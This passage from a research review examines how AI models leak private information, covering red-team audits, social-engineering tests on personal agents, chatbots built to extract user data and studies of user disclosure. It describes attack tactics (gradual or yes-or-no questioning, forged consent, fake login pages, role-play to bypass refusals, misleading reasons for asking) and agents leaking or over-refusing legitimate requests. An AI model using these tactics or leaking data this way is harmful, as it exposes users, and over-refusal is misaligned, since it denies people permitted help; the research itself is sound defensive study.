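| o3-mini | 53.4% | 60.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 72.9% | 95.2% |
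| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | not reported | 90.5% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | not reported | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |

Gomaa and colleagues summarise these results as a range of 37 to 88 per cent, but 37 per cent is the average over all three settings and 88 per cent is for travel alone. The more capable models generally completed more of the plan and leaked more. On travel tasks, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked more than twice as often as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

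The outside agent usually earned some trust first. In the conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, it gave useful recommendations and then, in the second or third turn, asked for something private, claiming that this was a standard requirement. One agent suggested places for climbing and diving before asking for the traveller's medical insurance number. The assistants never asked for proof that the requirement existed.

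In many of the leaks, the assistant gave too much detail. When an agent asked about recent purchases of outdoor gear, supposedly for a safety assessment, one assistant listed dates, prices and shops. It could have said only that the traveller owned climbing and diving equipment. Over a third of the attacks targeted information that the assistant was supposed to share in a vaguer form. In the insurance setting, Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 94 per cent of these attacks, compared with 58 per cent of attacks on details unrelated to the task.

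Newer models have since replaced all seven, and a later study suggests the opposite. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants a written policy on what to protect and tested them on 7,852 invented cases in ten fields, including medicine, recruitment and housing. The leading models, including GPT-5.4, withheld over 99 per cent of the protected details. The weakest of the smaller open models that people can run on their own devices leaked more than half. Across 20 models, those that scored better on graduate-level science questions tended to withhold more (correlation 0.75).

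Narrowing down the secret with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions was the most damaging strategy. Approaching the secret gradually over three to six turns was also effective. The models resisted a single direct request more easily.

Whether the assistant had a written policy may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Gomaa and colleagues describe giving the assistant a task and access to data and tools, but no list of details to protect. Without such a list, a capable assistant may search the records more thoroughly and pass on more of what it finds, whereas the same ability may help it follow the rules when it has them. The Gemini results fit this explanation, since Pro leaked far more than Flash in the travel tasks but kept secrets far better under pressure in PasswordEval, where the rule was explicit. Testing the same models on the same attacks with and without a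 policy would show whether the explanation is right.

The 99 per cent figure also somewhat overstates how well the leading models protect private records. It is the share of details withheld, so with ten protected details per case, an assistant could score 99 per cent and still leak something in up to one conversation in ten. The scoring program searched for known wording and could miss a paraphrase. Zheng and colleagues used one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write the questions and conduct the main tests, so a stronger questioner might have obtained more details.

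How assistants rank depends on the kind of attack. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Opus as the attacker, in 60 conversations per model for each task. When the task was to protect a session password, Opus failed 38 times, GPT-5.4 14 times and Gemini 12 times. When the attacker claimed false authority to get a paper accepted, Opus never failed, GPT-5.4 failed once and Gemini failed 47 times. In one conversation, Opus refused a direct request for the password, then included it in a later explanation.

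### Impostors and personal agents

An agent that controls someone's accounts can do more harm than one that only answers questions. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models respond to *social engineering* (manipulating a target through impersonation, misplaced trust or pressure). The models acted as agents managing an invented person's messages, payments and passwords in more than 30 simulated apps. GPT-5.4 played the impostor, who might pose as a relative with a medical emergency and ask for a small sum, then for larger ones.

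The research team wrote 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English with advice from anti-fraud specialists. An attack counted as successful if the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away login details, so the rates below don't measure privacy leaks alone. The last column comes from separate tests in which a real contact made a legitimate request.

| Model | Attack success, Chinese | Attack success, English | Refused legitimate requests, Chinese |
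|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | not tested | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 0% |

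GPT-5.4 was among the safest models in Chinese, partly because it refused many requests, including nearly half of the legitimate ones. Attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often in English, while Gemini 3.1 did better in English than in Chinese. The researchers wrote separate tasks to suit each culture, so the gap may come from the scenarios as well as the language.

The failures most relevant to privacy involved passwords. In one recurring pattern, the impostor sent a link to a fake login page, and the agent opened the page, fetched the real login details from the password manager and submitted them. A person might hesitate while looking up the password, but the agent had immediate access to it.

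The impostor succeeded much more often in the harder tasks, where the agent could no longer reach the user's family to check the story. He and colleagues conclude that being able to check is the main defence. But the impostor in those tasks also knew more about the user, including medical records and recent payments, so either change could explain the rise. Across the 11 models tested in Chinese, the agents also verified only about 14.5 per cent of the claims they could have checked.

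Adding blatant commands to ignore safety rules had opposite effects on different models. In the Chinese tasks, the commands raised the attack success rate against GPT-6 from 16.9 to 42.5 per cent but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0 to 15.6 per cent. The commands may have helped Opus detect attacks that it would otherwise have missed.

*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same group, let the impostor send forged images, documents, websites and videos. Success rates ranged from 7.1 per cent against Claude Opus 5 to 34.5 per cent against GPT-5.6-Sol. Opus 5 also refused 32.1 per cent of legitimate requests. Adding forged material to attacks raised their success rate from 19.9 to 29.2 per cent, even though the agents checked more of the claims. Success rates were lower than in the group's other study, but the two aren't directly comparable because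 this one used different tasks and had DeepSeek v4 Pro play the impostor.

### From simulated adversaries to human ones

A successful simulated attack is good evidence that a person could succeed too, because the assistant receives only text and would respond in much the same way if a person typed the same messages. Zhang and Yang tried their impersonation tactic on a ChatGPT browser agent connected to a real Outlook account. The agent accepted the forged consent and disclosed a mental health diagnosis in three of five trials. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the tactic can work outside a simulation.

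An assistant that resists a simulated questioner may still give way to a person with a better plan, so a failed simulated attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. He et al. compared attack plans written by people and by three language models, using Qwen3-8B as the target. The human plans succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time and the best set of model-written plans 31.3 per cent. The models' plans often involved requesting implausible sums too soon or mentioning things that weren't in the user's records. The people had real fraud cases and specialist advice, and spent about an hour on each plan, while the models got only the setting and the difficulty level. The gap might shrink if the models had the same help.

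A simulated adversary may also use tactics that people wouldn't think to try. In the forged-consent attack, the questioner wrote in the data subject's name from its own email account. A person used to dealing with human secretaries might never attempt this, because it would hardly fool one, but anyone who read about it could copy it.

Success rates in these audits also do not show how often leaks happen in ordinary use. The simulated questioner always tries to get the secret and can continue for 100 turns. Most people would give up much sooner, and many would never ask. Live tests and incident reports are needed to learn how real questioners behave.

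A human questioner may also have knowledge that the simulation leaves out. Maria's manager knows which mornings she has taken off and whether she has stopped drinking coffee. He can combine this with a vague answer from the chatbot, then watch her at work to see whether his guess was right.

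## Simulated conversations in which nobody is attacking

An assistant can leak private facts to someone who never tried to get them. It may mention a user's divorce in a letter to a landlord, or explain why its owner is in a hurry while negotiating for them. Researchers study how often this happens by simulating conversations in which everyone is only trying to finish a task.

### Group negotiations

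The first *MAGPIE* paper, from June 2025, simulated 158 negotiations, each with two to four agents, over matters such as university admissions, salaries and organ transplants. Each agent was told which of its facts were private and the penalty for revealing each one. The agents talked in a group chat until they agreed or ten rounds had passed. A leak counted only if the exact private value appeared in the chat, so the leak rates exclude hints and paraphrases.

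The table compares these chats with a single direct request for a private value.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 5.7% | 21.6% | 31.4% | 82.5% |
| Group chat, passive | 16.0% | 27.4% | 22.7% | 28.8% |
| Group chat, active questioning | 59.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 60.0% |

Each agent in the active chats had an incentive to pry, because it was promised extra points for any private number it extracted from the others. The passive chats are better evidence about ordinary cooperation. *MAGPIE* says agents in these chats did not inquire about each other's data, but they were still told to feel free to ask questions, so some of the leaks may have been answers to other agents' questions.

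GPT-4o leaked almost three times as often in the passive chats as when someone asked for the secret directly, perhaps because a discussion of deadlines is less likely to trigger a trained refusal. In one negotiation over computer chips, a team leader's agent revealed that the team could manage with fewer chips by working overtime. However, ten rounds of chat give a model more chances to leak than a single request does. Llama showed the opposite pattern, leaking more often when asked directly. Many of the secrets were commercial, such as the value of a contract, so the rates may not apply to personal data.

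A second *MAGPIE* paper tested newer models on 200 tasks with three to seven agents, and counted a leak if GPT-5 could infer the private fact from the conversation. When the instructions listed what to withhold, GPT-5 leaked 25.0 per cent of its private items, Claude Opus 4.1 31.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.7 per cent. Most of these leaks were partial, and the five models tested disclosed between 5.0 and 10.5 per cent of the items in full. Telling the models exactly what was private helped only modestly, as total leakage was 4 to 10 percentage points higher without the list.

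### Messages written from stored memories

A model can also overshare without a conversation partner. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models the stored facts about one of ten invented people and had the models write a single message, such as a loan application. Each person had roughly 147 facts. For an average task, about seven were necessary and 84 were inappropriate to share. The researchers left the rest unscored because it was unclear whether they should be shared.

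Violations were measured as a worst case, so a fact counted if the model revealed it in even one of five attempts at any task where it should not have. *Completeness* was the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
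| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The two-thirds figure for Qwen3 32B is a total over many messages, across which small risks add up. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1 per cent of the facts after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. With five attempts per task, the total rose to 25.1 per cent. It would have been about 40 per cent if every fact had had the same, independent chance of leaking on each attempt, so here too some facts were more prone to leak than others. But different facts also leaked on different attempts, so trying a request once is not enough to check whether an assistant keeps information private.

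The models' messages often covered the right subject but in too much detail. GPT-5 disclosed 81.7 per cent of the necessary financial facts to a financial aid office, but also 14.3 per cent of the unnecessary ones. In other messages, models gave a divorce case number to an employer's benefits office and disclosed a suspended nursing licence to a landlord.

### One turn or six

Sharma and colleagues created the *Loose Lips* test by turning the same profiles into conversations between two agents. The first agent opens with a task, such as asking for a loan, and the second plays the loan officer. Each has the memories of a different invented person and can't see the other's. Neither is told to extract secrets. Pairing each of ten people with the other nine across 49 tasks gives 4,410 combinations. Seven open models played the first agent and five played the second, and the researchers counted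 the first agent's leaks.

The leakage rate is the share of facts the agent should have withheld that it stated in full. The researchers compared conversations of one and six turns for three of the models. These are the rates without any privacy instruction:

| Model | One turn | Six turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.58% | 4.95% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 2.39% | 2.36% | 1.0 |
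| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55% | 0.77% | 1.4 |

The paper's table lists these rates as ten times higher, but its text and charts agree with the lower values. The threefold rise the paper reports comes from a single model. If tasks here also average 84 inappropriate facts, that model went from revealing about one such fact per conversation to about four. According to the text, both Thinking models leaked more in longer conversations, but the 8B model's rate did not change.

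Leakage peaked early in the six-turn conversations. Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 4.6 per cent of the protected facts in its second turn and 1.3 per cent in its sixth. These two figures add up to more than the 4.95 per cent leaked over the whole conversation, so the single-turn figures probably include facts the model had already revealed. New leaks may therefore have declined even faster.

Average leakage stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 per cent whichever model played the landlord or loan officer. But a stronger questioner made a large difference in the hospital audit by Das and colleagues, so the model's skill may matter more when the conversation is meant to extract information.

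### Whether finishing the task requires leaking

Sharma and colleagues conclude that capability and leakage are coupled and call this a structural feature of current agents. The next table gives averages over six-turn conversations, with the models ordered by leakage.

| Model | Completeness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 27.8% | 1.8% |
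| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 33.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 40.5% | 4.0% |

Across the seven models, those that shared more of what the task required also leaked more, with a correlation of about 0.92. But completeness measures how many of the necessary facts an agent mentions, which is a narrow kind of capability. A model that says more will score higher on both completeness and leakage, even if its judgement is no better.

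Model size, a more common measure of capability, does not support the claim. The two smallest models leaked the most, and the 30B model leaked less than either. The larger Llama model leaked more than the smaller one but less than every Qwen model. Llama 3.1 70B also completed slightly more of the task than Qwen3-8B-Thinking while leaking about a third less, so completing more of the task does not always mean leaking more.

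Usefulness and leakage are less closely linked in other tests. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.35 between completeness and violations. GPT-5 included nearly as many necessary facts as Qwen3 32B, with little more than a third of the violations. In the second *MAGPIE* paper, GPT-5 leaked least and generally satisfied the most task requirements, although its agents rarely reached an agreement. Gomaa and colleagues found that more capable assistants tended to leak more, but their assistants faced a hostile agent.

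Negotiations give a weaker test of the claim. In the first *MAGPIE* paper, tasks with leakage of 10 per cent or less succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 29.7 per cent overall. But the researchers designed the tasks so that withholding all private information would hinder a solution, which built in some link between leaking and succeeding.

Pressure to be helpful has a clearer effect on leakage than capability does. When Sharma and colleagues told the same models to put the task first, completeness rose by about 17 per cent and leakage by 39 per cent. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model further for helpfulness can have a similar effect. The model may start adding stored facts where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

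Sharma and colleagues also tried instructing models to consider who was sending the information, who would receive it and for what task. They report that this cut leakage by about 61 per cent on average, with almost no change in completeness. This suggests that leakage and completeness are not tightly coupled, but the figures for individual models suggest a smaller benefit. In six-turn conversations, leakage fell by 43 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 16 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Thinking, and rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B.

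Mireshghallah and colleagues found that privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also leave out more of what the task needed. Their strictest instruction was to include only the absolute minimum, whereas the one in *Loose Lips* was to consider whether each disclosure suited its setting. This difference in wording may explain why the instructions differed in how much they hurt task performance, though the two studies also used different models.

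### Private facts in written reasoning

As Sam and colleagues found with passwords, a model's written reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, can contain secrets that its reply leaves out.

Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes the reply itself safer. In *Loose Lips*, the reasoning version of each Qwen model leaked 0.4 percentage points more than the version without reasoning, and completed more of the task. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model committed fewer violations with reasoning. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether agents state sensitive conclusions they can infer from scattered information. Turning on reasoning lowered leakage in the final reply from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent, but some conclusions then appeared only in the reasoning trace.

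The evidence about reasoning traces is more consistent. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave open models the profiles of 20 invented people and asked whether to share particular details in situations such as booking a restaurant. They instructed the models to write placeholders such as "<name>" in their reasoning instead of the real values. Eight reasoning models nevertheless used private data in 19 to 78 per cent of their traces, and none used placeholders in more than about 5 per cent.

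Models usually leaked information, such as someone's age, by writing it in the trace when asked for it and only then considering whether to share it. Green and colleagues hand-labelled 100 traces that contained leaks, and about three quarters of the labels described this kind of recall.

They also forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175. This made the replies about 10 percentage points more private, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12 points. The models also shared details less often when they should have shared them. When the researchers replaced the private data in the traces with placeholders before the models wrote their replies, appropriate sharing fell by about 8 points on average and the privacy of the replies improved by only 3.

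Counting leaks in replies alone can mislead, because models may also leak data in their reasoning traces. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave newer models three people's invented records and told them to disclose each record only to its owner. Reasoning cut the share of Qwen3 8B's replies that leaked from 55 to 42 per cent, but the model exposed protected data in either the reply or the trace 65 per cent of the time. Across the models tested, 3 to 49 per cent of responses leaked only in the trace.

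Most of those requests were attempts to get someone else's data, so the rates don't describe innocent use. In the same study, Olmo 3 7B Think also copied protected records into up to 32 per cent of its responses to questions unrelated to personal data. Adding an instruction to keep personal data out of the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

A leak in a trace harms someone only if another person can read the trace. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that some products show the trace to the user, and that people may later read it in stored logs or through monitoring, debugging and review tools. If a trace mentions Maria's scan but her manager sees only the reply, he won't learn about the scan from the trace, though a technician reading the logs still could.

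Part of the reasoning trace sometimes appears in the reply. Green and colleagues found signs of this in 5.6 per cent of outputs on average, and in 26.4 per cent for the worst model. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give a user's age, then resumed reasoning in the reply and stated the age.

Some software also keeps the reasoning trace in the context for later turns. Otroshi Shahreza removed the other people's records after the first turn but left the reasoning in place, then asked the model what it had found. When the reasoning contained a leak that the first reply had withheld, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. The other models almost never did. Deleting a record from the context is therefore not enough if the model has already copied it into its reasoning. Training may help. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto,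 Li and colleagues (2026) improved privacy scores by up to 51.9 percentage points by teaching models to follow instructions while they reason, though the models sometimes did worse at the task.

### Whose privacy norms the labels represent

For *CIMemories*, GPT-5 decided which disclosures were inappropriate. It judged each combination of fact and task ten times in each of three roles taken from older privacy surveys: a person who distrusts organisations, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who worries little. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all the judgements agreed. Sharma and colleagues used a weighted mix of the three roles, so their labels probably include more disputed cases.

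Requiring the three roles to agree removes many doubtful cases, but one model plays all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people. The roles also describe attitudes to companies and governments, which indicate little about what a person would want a landlord or a relative to know. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it may have benefited from being judged against its own views.

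Models can also be inconsistent about privacy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the private facts for the first *MAGPIE* paper, but when the researchers later asked it to sort them by whether they could be shared, it marked 43.6 per cent as fit to share. People marked only 10.2 per cent that way.

People don't always agree with each other either. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), Tamber, Puri and colleagues collected judgements from 599 people on messages written by agents. Two people agreed on whether a message leaked something sensitive 78.4 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, that is 0.56. Agreement on everyday messages could be lower, because the researchers included a pair of messages only if three models had all found a leak in at least one of them. That filter also removed any leak that people would notice but one of the models would miss.

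*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) had 677 people and 13 models rate how private various texts were, from blog posts to medical questions. The people agreed little with one another, and the models matched the average human rating better than they matched individuals. A model may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for majority opinion on obvious cases. But the participants rated how sensitive a text was without considering who would receive it, and whether a disclosure is a leak depends on the recipient.

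Labels made by a model are more useful for comparing two assistants on the same clear cases than for estimating how often people would feel wronged. A person's wishes can also differ from the majority's. Most people might see no harm in an assistant telling Maria's sister about the scan, but it would still be a leak if Maria has not yet told her family.

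## Studies of people: what users disclose and how chatbots draw out more

The assistants in these simulations held facts that researchers had invented. A real chatbot gets much of its private information from its users, and what they type can later leak from the context, stored memories or a model trained on their chats.

Users also disclose information about other people. If Maria's sister asks a chatbot how to support Maria through her pregnancy, she reveals the pregnancy in a conversation Maria has never seen.

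### A trial of chatbots designed to collect personal data

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an operator could design a chatbot to extract personal data from its users. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 502 passed the quality checks. Each person was randomly assigned to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of three open models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B) and four sets of instructions. Participants could talk about whatever they liked and learned the purpose of the study only afterwards.

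The benign chatbot had no instruction to collect anything. The direct chatbot had to ask for personal details in every turn, and the user-benefits chatbot had to answer the person's question before asking. The reciprocal chatbot also answered first, but it had to sympathise, tell short stories about other people's experiences, avoid judging and promise confidentiality. The models refused plain orders to collect personal data, so the researchers gave them a role in which building a profile of someone seemed normal. Dishonest operators, like dishonest users, can therefore use role-play to get around a model's refusals.

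| Chatbot | Personal data obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Participants confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least, usually almost none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 16 |
| User-benefits | About as much as direct | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | Lower than direct or user-benefits | 4 |

More than 90 per cent of the people who talked to a manipulative chatbot disclosed personal information. They most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. The user-benefits chatbot was instructed to answer users before asking for personal details, but this gave it no clear advantage, perhaps because the direct chatbot did the same in 54 per cent of its conversations without being instructed to.

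Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the winning strategy, although it obtained less data than the other two manipulative designs. They argue that people found it less risky and told it the truth more often. The evidence on truthfulness comes from 70 participants who said they had given false details. The researchers could check 41 of them, mostly against Prolific's records, and confirmed that 40 had. Only four of those 40 had talked to the reciprocal chatbot. But the researchers do not report how many true details each design obtained, so the direct chatbot may still have collected more accurate information in total.

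The larger Llama model obtained more personal data than either small model. Mistral often stopped asking for it after the first two or three exchanges, so part of the difference between models came from how long they kept following the operator's instructions.

The researchers also gave 50 other people an optional form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 12 of them (24 per cent) filled in anything, compared with 79 of the 83 people who talked to the user-benefits and reciprocal versions of the larger Llama model. The comparison is biased in the chatbots' favour, since the form began with an option to continue without giving any data, and the researchers deliberately chose two chatbots that had been especially successful.

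### Why the reciprocal chatbot seemed less risky

People preferred the reciprocal chatbot, apparently because its questions fitted the conversation. It asked for personal data about as often as the other two manipulative designs, but its questions usually followed from what the person had just said, so answering them looked like part of getting help. In contrast, when one participant asked the user-benefits chatbot for advice on changing jobs, it asked for a name and an age, while the participant had expected questions about skills.

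Participants expressed discomfort in 34 per cent of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19 per cent of those with the user-benefits chatbot. None reported discomfort with the reciprocal one, although a few found its stories about other people fake or unnecessary. Trust did not differ significantly between the reciprocal chatbot and the benign one.

In terms of contextual integrity, people could judge whether a question fit the topic, but they could not see who would receive the answer. A question relevant to someone's problem can still serve an operator who wants to sell the answer.

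The trial can't show which part of the reciprocal design mattered, because the chatbot received all its instructions together. The promise of confidentiality alone, without the sympathy or stories, may have lowered the perceived risk.

### Steering people towards a chosen kind of information

A fraudster may want a specific kind of personal information, such as a phone number or bank details. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could obtain one particular kind of information while appearing to help with something else. In November 2024 they recruited 84 adults, mostly university students, through WeChat groups in China. The participants' average age was 24, and each had nine conversations about study, work or everyday life.

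In some groups, the chatbot targeted one of six kinds of information, including finances, health and login details. A conversation counted as a success if the user disclosed at least one item of that kind. To protect participants' anonymity, the researchers did not check whether the disclosures were true.

| How the chatbot steered the conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No set strategy (baseline) | 32.7% |
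| Made a false assumption for the user to correct | 46.2% |
| Moved gradually from ordinary topics to private ones | 49.5% |
| Mentioned what other people do | 53.5% |
| Used one of the four strategies at random in each turn | 56.8% |
| Gave a misleading reason for asking | 63.3% |
| Chose a strategy to suit the user's apparent willingness and ability to disclose | 73.3% |

The baseline chatbot also had instructions to obtain the information and hide the attempt, but it had no set strategy for doing so. The table therefore shows what a strategy adds to those instructions, not how the chatbots compare with an ordinary one.

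Every strategy beat the baseline, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is a 205 per cent increase in success, from a different baseline of 20.2 per cent to an average of 61.7 per cent with strategies. The six strategy rates in the table average 57.1 per cent, only 75 per cent above the 32.7 per cent baseline. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the two baselines differ. They also report an average of 0.31 targeted items per conversation for the chatbot that mentioned other people, which can't be right if 53.5 per cent of its conversations yielded at least one item.

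The groups were also very small, averaging six people each, because the study had seven versions of the chatbot, each with and without a target. One unusually talkative person could noticeably change a group's result over nine conversations.

Users disclosed login or identity details, the most sensitive information, in 43.7 per cent of conversations where the chatbot targeted those details, and in none where it had no target. In one conversation, a student who wanted help with exam revision gave a phone number after the chatbot offered to set up personalised reminders. In another, a user refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it. This is only one case, but it suggests that a fixed rule may protect people better than judging each request by how reasonable it sounds.

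Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants failed to notice the manipulation. Their main evidence is that participants rated the most successful chatbot no worse than the baseline for trust and satisfaction, but the study was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants' comments are better evidence. One thought the questions were there to help the chatbot solve the task, and another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic.

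The researchers also report that the attack worked equally well with large and small models. However, those models only planned the approach and refined the instructions, while GPT-4o wrote every reply. The study therefore doesn't show that a small model could carry out the whole attack.

### What people disclose without prompting

Records of real conversations show what people disclose to chatbots that are not trying to extract anything. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), one of the first detailed studies, sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The users had agreed to share their data in return for free access.

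A detection program found personal details in over 70 per cent of the sampled queries. That figure overstates how often people revealed private information, because the program also counted the names of organisations and fictional characters. For example, it found a person's name in 89 per cent of requests for stories. It also found personal details in 48 per cent of translation requests. Someone who pastes in a private email to translate may focus on the language and overlook the names in it.

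The study also found that such programs miss much private information. Almost 15 per cent of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that the program was not designed to detect. A filter that removes names and phone numbers would not remove these disclosures.

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger set of conversations, which users had shared through public links. The researchers collected the conversations in August 2025 and analysed 100,342 of them from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. They removed the chatbots' replies and used a language model to look for private information in the users' messages.

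The model detected at least one privacy issue in 8.1 per cent of the conversations. The rate was 7 per cent for ChatGPT, 10 per cent for Gemini and 37 per cent for Copilot. The overall rate is close to ChatGPT's because most of the conversations were with ChatGPT. About three quarters of the issues were low-risk, such as a detail that would not identify anyone by itself. High-risk issues made up 20.6 per cent, and critical issues, which include passwords and identifiable health records, made up 2.6 per cent.

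These figures depend on a fairly unreliable detector. Three experts reviewed 200 conversations and found private information in 100 of them. The detector missed 31 of those and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. It was especially prone to wrongly flagging places, such as city names the experts considered harmless, and location was the largest category in the results. The errors in this sample can't be used to correct the 8.1 per cent figure. If the detector wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all harmless conversations, it would have flagged at least 14 per cent of the whole collection, so the sample must have been harder to classify than the rest.

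The manual checks also found private details that came from the chatbot's replies, sometimes because it had carried them over from an earlier conversation. A user who shares one chat can therefore publish something they typed weeks before in another chat they never meant to share.

### Whether people become less careful as they talk

About 2 per cent of the shared conversations contained more than roughly 15,000 characters of user text. Mollaeefar and colleagues found privacy issues in 20 per cent of these, about 2.5 times the overall rate. More text gives a user more opportunities to disclose something, which could explain the whole difference. The rate for shorter conversations was 7.9 per cent, so three of them combined would have about a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one issue, assuming the risks were independent. Many of the long conversations were at least as long as three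 shorter ones combined.

The timing of the disclosures is harder to explain. The researchers divided each of the 407 long conversations with privacy issues into quarters by number of user messages, then identified which quarter each of the 1,182 disclosures fell in.

| Part of the conversation | Share of disclosures |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 12.6% |
| Second quarter | 12.1% |
| Third quarter | 15.3% |
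| Last quarter | 60.0% |

Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may gradually become less aware of privacy as they talk. They compare this to how people confide more in each other as a relationship develops. They acknowledge that the task itself could also explain the pattern, since people may give background first and specific details later.

The pattern fits the second explanation better. If awareness faded gradually, disclosures should increase gradually, but they were almost level for three quarters of the conversation and then roughly quadrupled. A task that needs details late would produce such a jump. For example, someone might spend twenty messages improving a job application, then add their address and phone number to the finished version. The conversation ends soon afterwards, so the details fall in the last quarter.

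The severity of the disclosures also gives little support to the idea that users' awareness fades. The last quarter contained 65 per cent of the low-risk disclosures but only 54 per cent of the high-risk ones. If users were becoming less careful, the high-risk disclosures should have been at least as concentrated at the end.

The method may also exaggerate the jump. The quarters are based on the number of messages, so a long document pasted into the final message can add several disclosures to the last quarter. The statistical test treated all 1,182 disclosures as independent, although conversations contained about three on average and some may have contained many more.

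Users' awareness of privacy could still fade as a conversation goes on, leading them to disclose more than the task alone would explain. An experiment could test this by giving people the same task, requiring the same details at the same step, and varying only how long they had been talking beforehand. The result would affect how to design warnings for users. A privacy reminder might help someone who has become careless, but someone who needs an address in a letter would do better to add it outside the chat.

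### What users believe happens to their words

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a US survey in which 82 per cent of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. They objected to sharing it whatever the content, recipient or purpose, particularly without informed consent or anonymisation. People who disclose private facts to chatbots therefore probably consider those facts sensitive.

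In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a month. Only 7 per cent had opted out of having their chats used for training. Many wrongly believed that opting out or deleting their data would remove information from a model that had already learned it. Neither step changes the weights of an existing model.

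Companies' policies do little to correct such beliefs. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found that the developers it examined train on chats by default, but their policies describe this in ambiguous words such as "may".

American users seem to distrust chatbots without doing much about it. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 of them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents averaged 2.3 for feeling well informed about privacy practices and 2.0 for confidence that chatbots handle personal data responsibly. About 41 per cent said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation.

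In the same survey, about 95 per cent of people said they would hesitate to share credit card numbers, 83 per cent phone numbers and 70 per cent medical information. But in a 2025 survey of 422 people by Zufferey and colleagues, as described by Mollaeefar and colleagues, chatbot users reported frequently sharing information about their health and lifestyle, though rarely identifiers or passwords. They may feel that a health problem is anonymous if they leave out their name, but an account usually has a name or email address attached to it.

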